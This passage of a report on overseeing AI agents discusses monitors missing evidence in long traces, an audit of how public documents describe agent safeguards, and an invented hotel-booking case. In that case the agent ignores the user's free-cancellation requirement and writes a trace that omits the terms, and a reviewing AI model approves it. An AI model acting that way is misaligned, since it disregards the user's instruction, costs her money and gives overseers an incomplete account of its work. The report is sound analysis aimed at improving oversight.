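But software monitors also do worse on long sessions. In FeedbackTrace, three monitors working from the ordinary trace cited a correct piece of evidence in, on average, 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The longer sessions may also have contained subtler decisions, so length may not explain the whole drop. Sun and colleagues found that the graph raised the average for the longest sessions by about 11 points. This suggests that a monitor can miss important evidence in a long trace even though it doesn't tire.

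The reply is probably right about known attacks, since Operator's monitor caught nearly all the attacks it was tested on and a distracted user would be unlikely to match that. The objection is stronger for mistakes about what the user wanted, because the monitor may have no more information about that than the agent does. Giving the monitor the user's original request and direct access to the website would probably help more than adding another AI model to read the agent's summary.

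### Records, undo and complaints

Shi and DiFranzo argue that leaving an agent unwatched shifts the work of verification rather than removing it. If a company provides only a detailed trace, they add, the user has to do that work, often when it is too late to change anything. A short summary can omit the step that mattered, and the agent that made a mistake may also write the explanation of it.

Their audit of 63 public documents, mentioned earlier, examined how clearly each one described the protections around an agent. These are the main results:

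| What the document described | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools or systems through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validation independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a harmful action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

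(In three rows, one document doesn't appear because the question didn't apply to it.)

Retrying a task didn't count as recovery, because it doesn't retract an email or refund a purchase. A feedback form didn't clearly count as a way to contest an action unless the document explained how someone would review the complaint. The only clear case came from general work on designing AI systems that people can challenge, and it didn't describe a working agent.

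The audit covers only what is written in the documents, and 46 of the 63 were research papers, where there is little reason to explain a refund policy. Shi and DiFranzo probably widened the gap as well by including only documents that described at least one mechanism connecting the agent to the outside world, which made tools easy to find. One person did the coding, and another might have judged the many partial cases differently. So the audit is good evidence that this literature contains much more about what agents do than about how to repair it, but it doesn't show that 61 of 63 systems lack a way to recover. It also doesn't test the claim that verification moves to the user, which rests on Shi and DiFranzo's argument.

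A record helps less when nobody can reverse the action. If an agent mistakenly buys a non-refundable ticket, for example, the user needs compensation. Undoing a change in one system may also leave its effects in another. An agent can restore a deleted calendar entry, but the guests may already have received the cancellation and made other plans. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that companies work out before release which effects they can reverse and which they can only compensate for.

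To complain about something the agent did, a person has to be able to identify the action, know who will review it and ask for a remedy before the evidence disappears. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier and showing each person only the part of the record they need. This would also help people who never used the agent, such as a passenger whose ticket it cancelled. Not every screenshot should be kept forever, because the record may contain private messages and other people's details.

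### One booking from permission to repair

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to book a colleague a hotel room from 3 to 5 March, with free cancellation, for no more than $400. She then goes into a meeting.

1. **Permission.** The agent may use one travel site, where the user is signed in and has a saved card. The software enforces the $400 limit. But the account also contains her colleague's other trips, and nothing prevents the agent from changing them. It doesn't, so this gap causes no harm today.
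2. **Action.** The hotel offers the same room for $395 with free cancellation or $380 without it. The agent chooses the cheaper one and pays. The site and the price are both within its limits.
3. **Record.** The trace says, "Booked double room, 3 to 5 March, $380." This is true, but it leaves out the cancellation terms.
4. **Check.** The injection monitor finds nothing because nobody attacked the agent. A second AI model reads the trace, sees the right dates and a price below $400, and approves the result. If it had compared the hotel's confirmation with the user's request, it would have found the mistake, but only after the agent had paid.
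5. **Repair.** A week later, the colleague can't travel. The agent can cancel the room, but the hotel keeps the $380. The hotel's records show an ordinary booking from the user's account, and she has to persuade the hotel or the agent's developer that the software ignored her instruction. Her saved request would help, if the developer has kept it and has a process for such complaints.

The limits, the monitor and the trace all worked as designed, and the user still lost $380. Checking the booking page against her original request just before payment could have caught the missing cancellation terms. The agent could then have switched to the $395 room without calling her out of the meeting.
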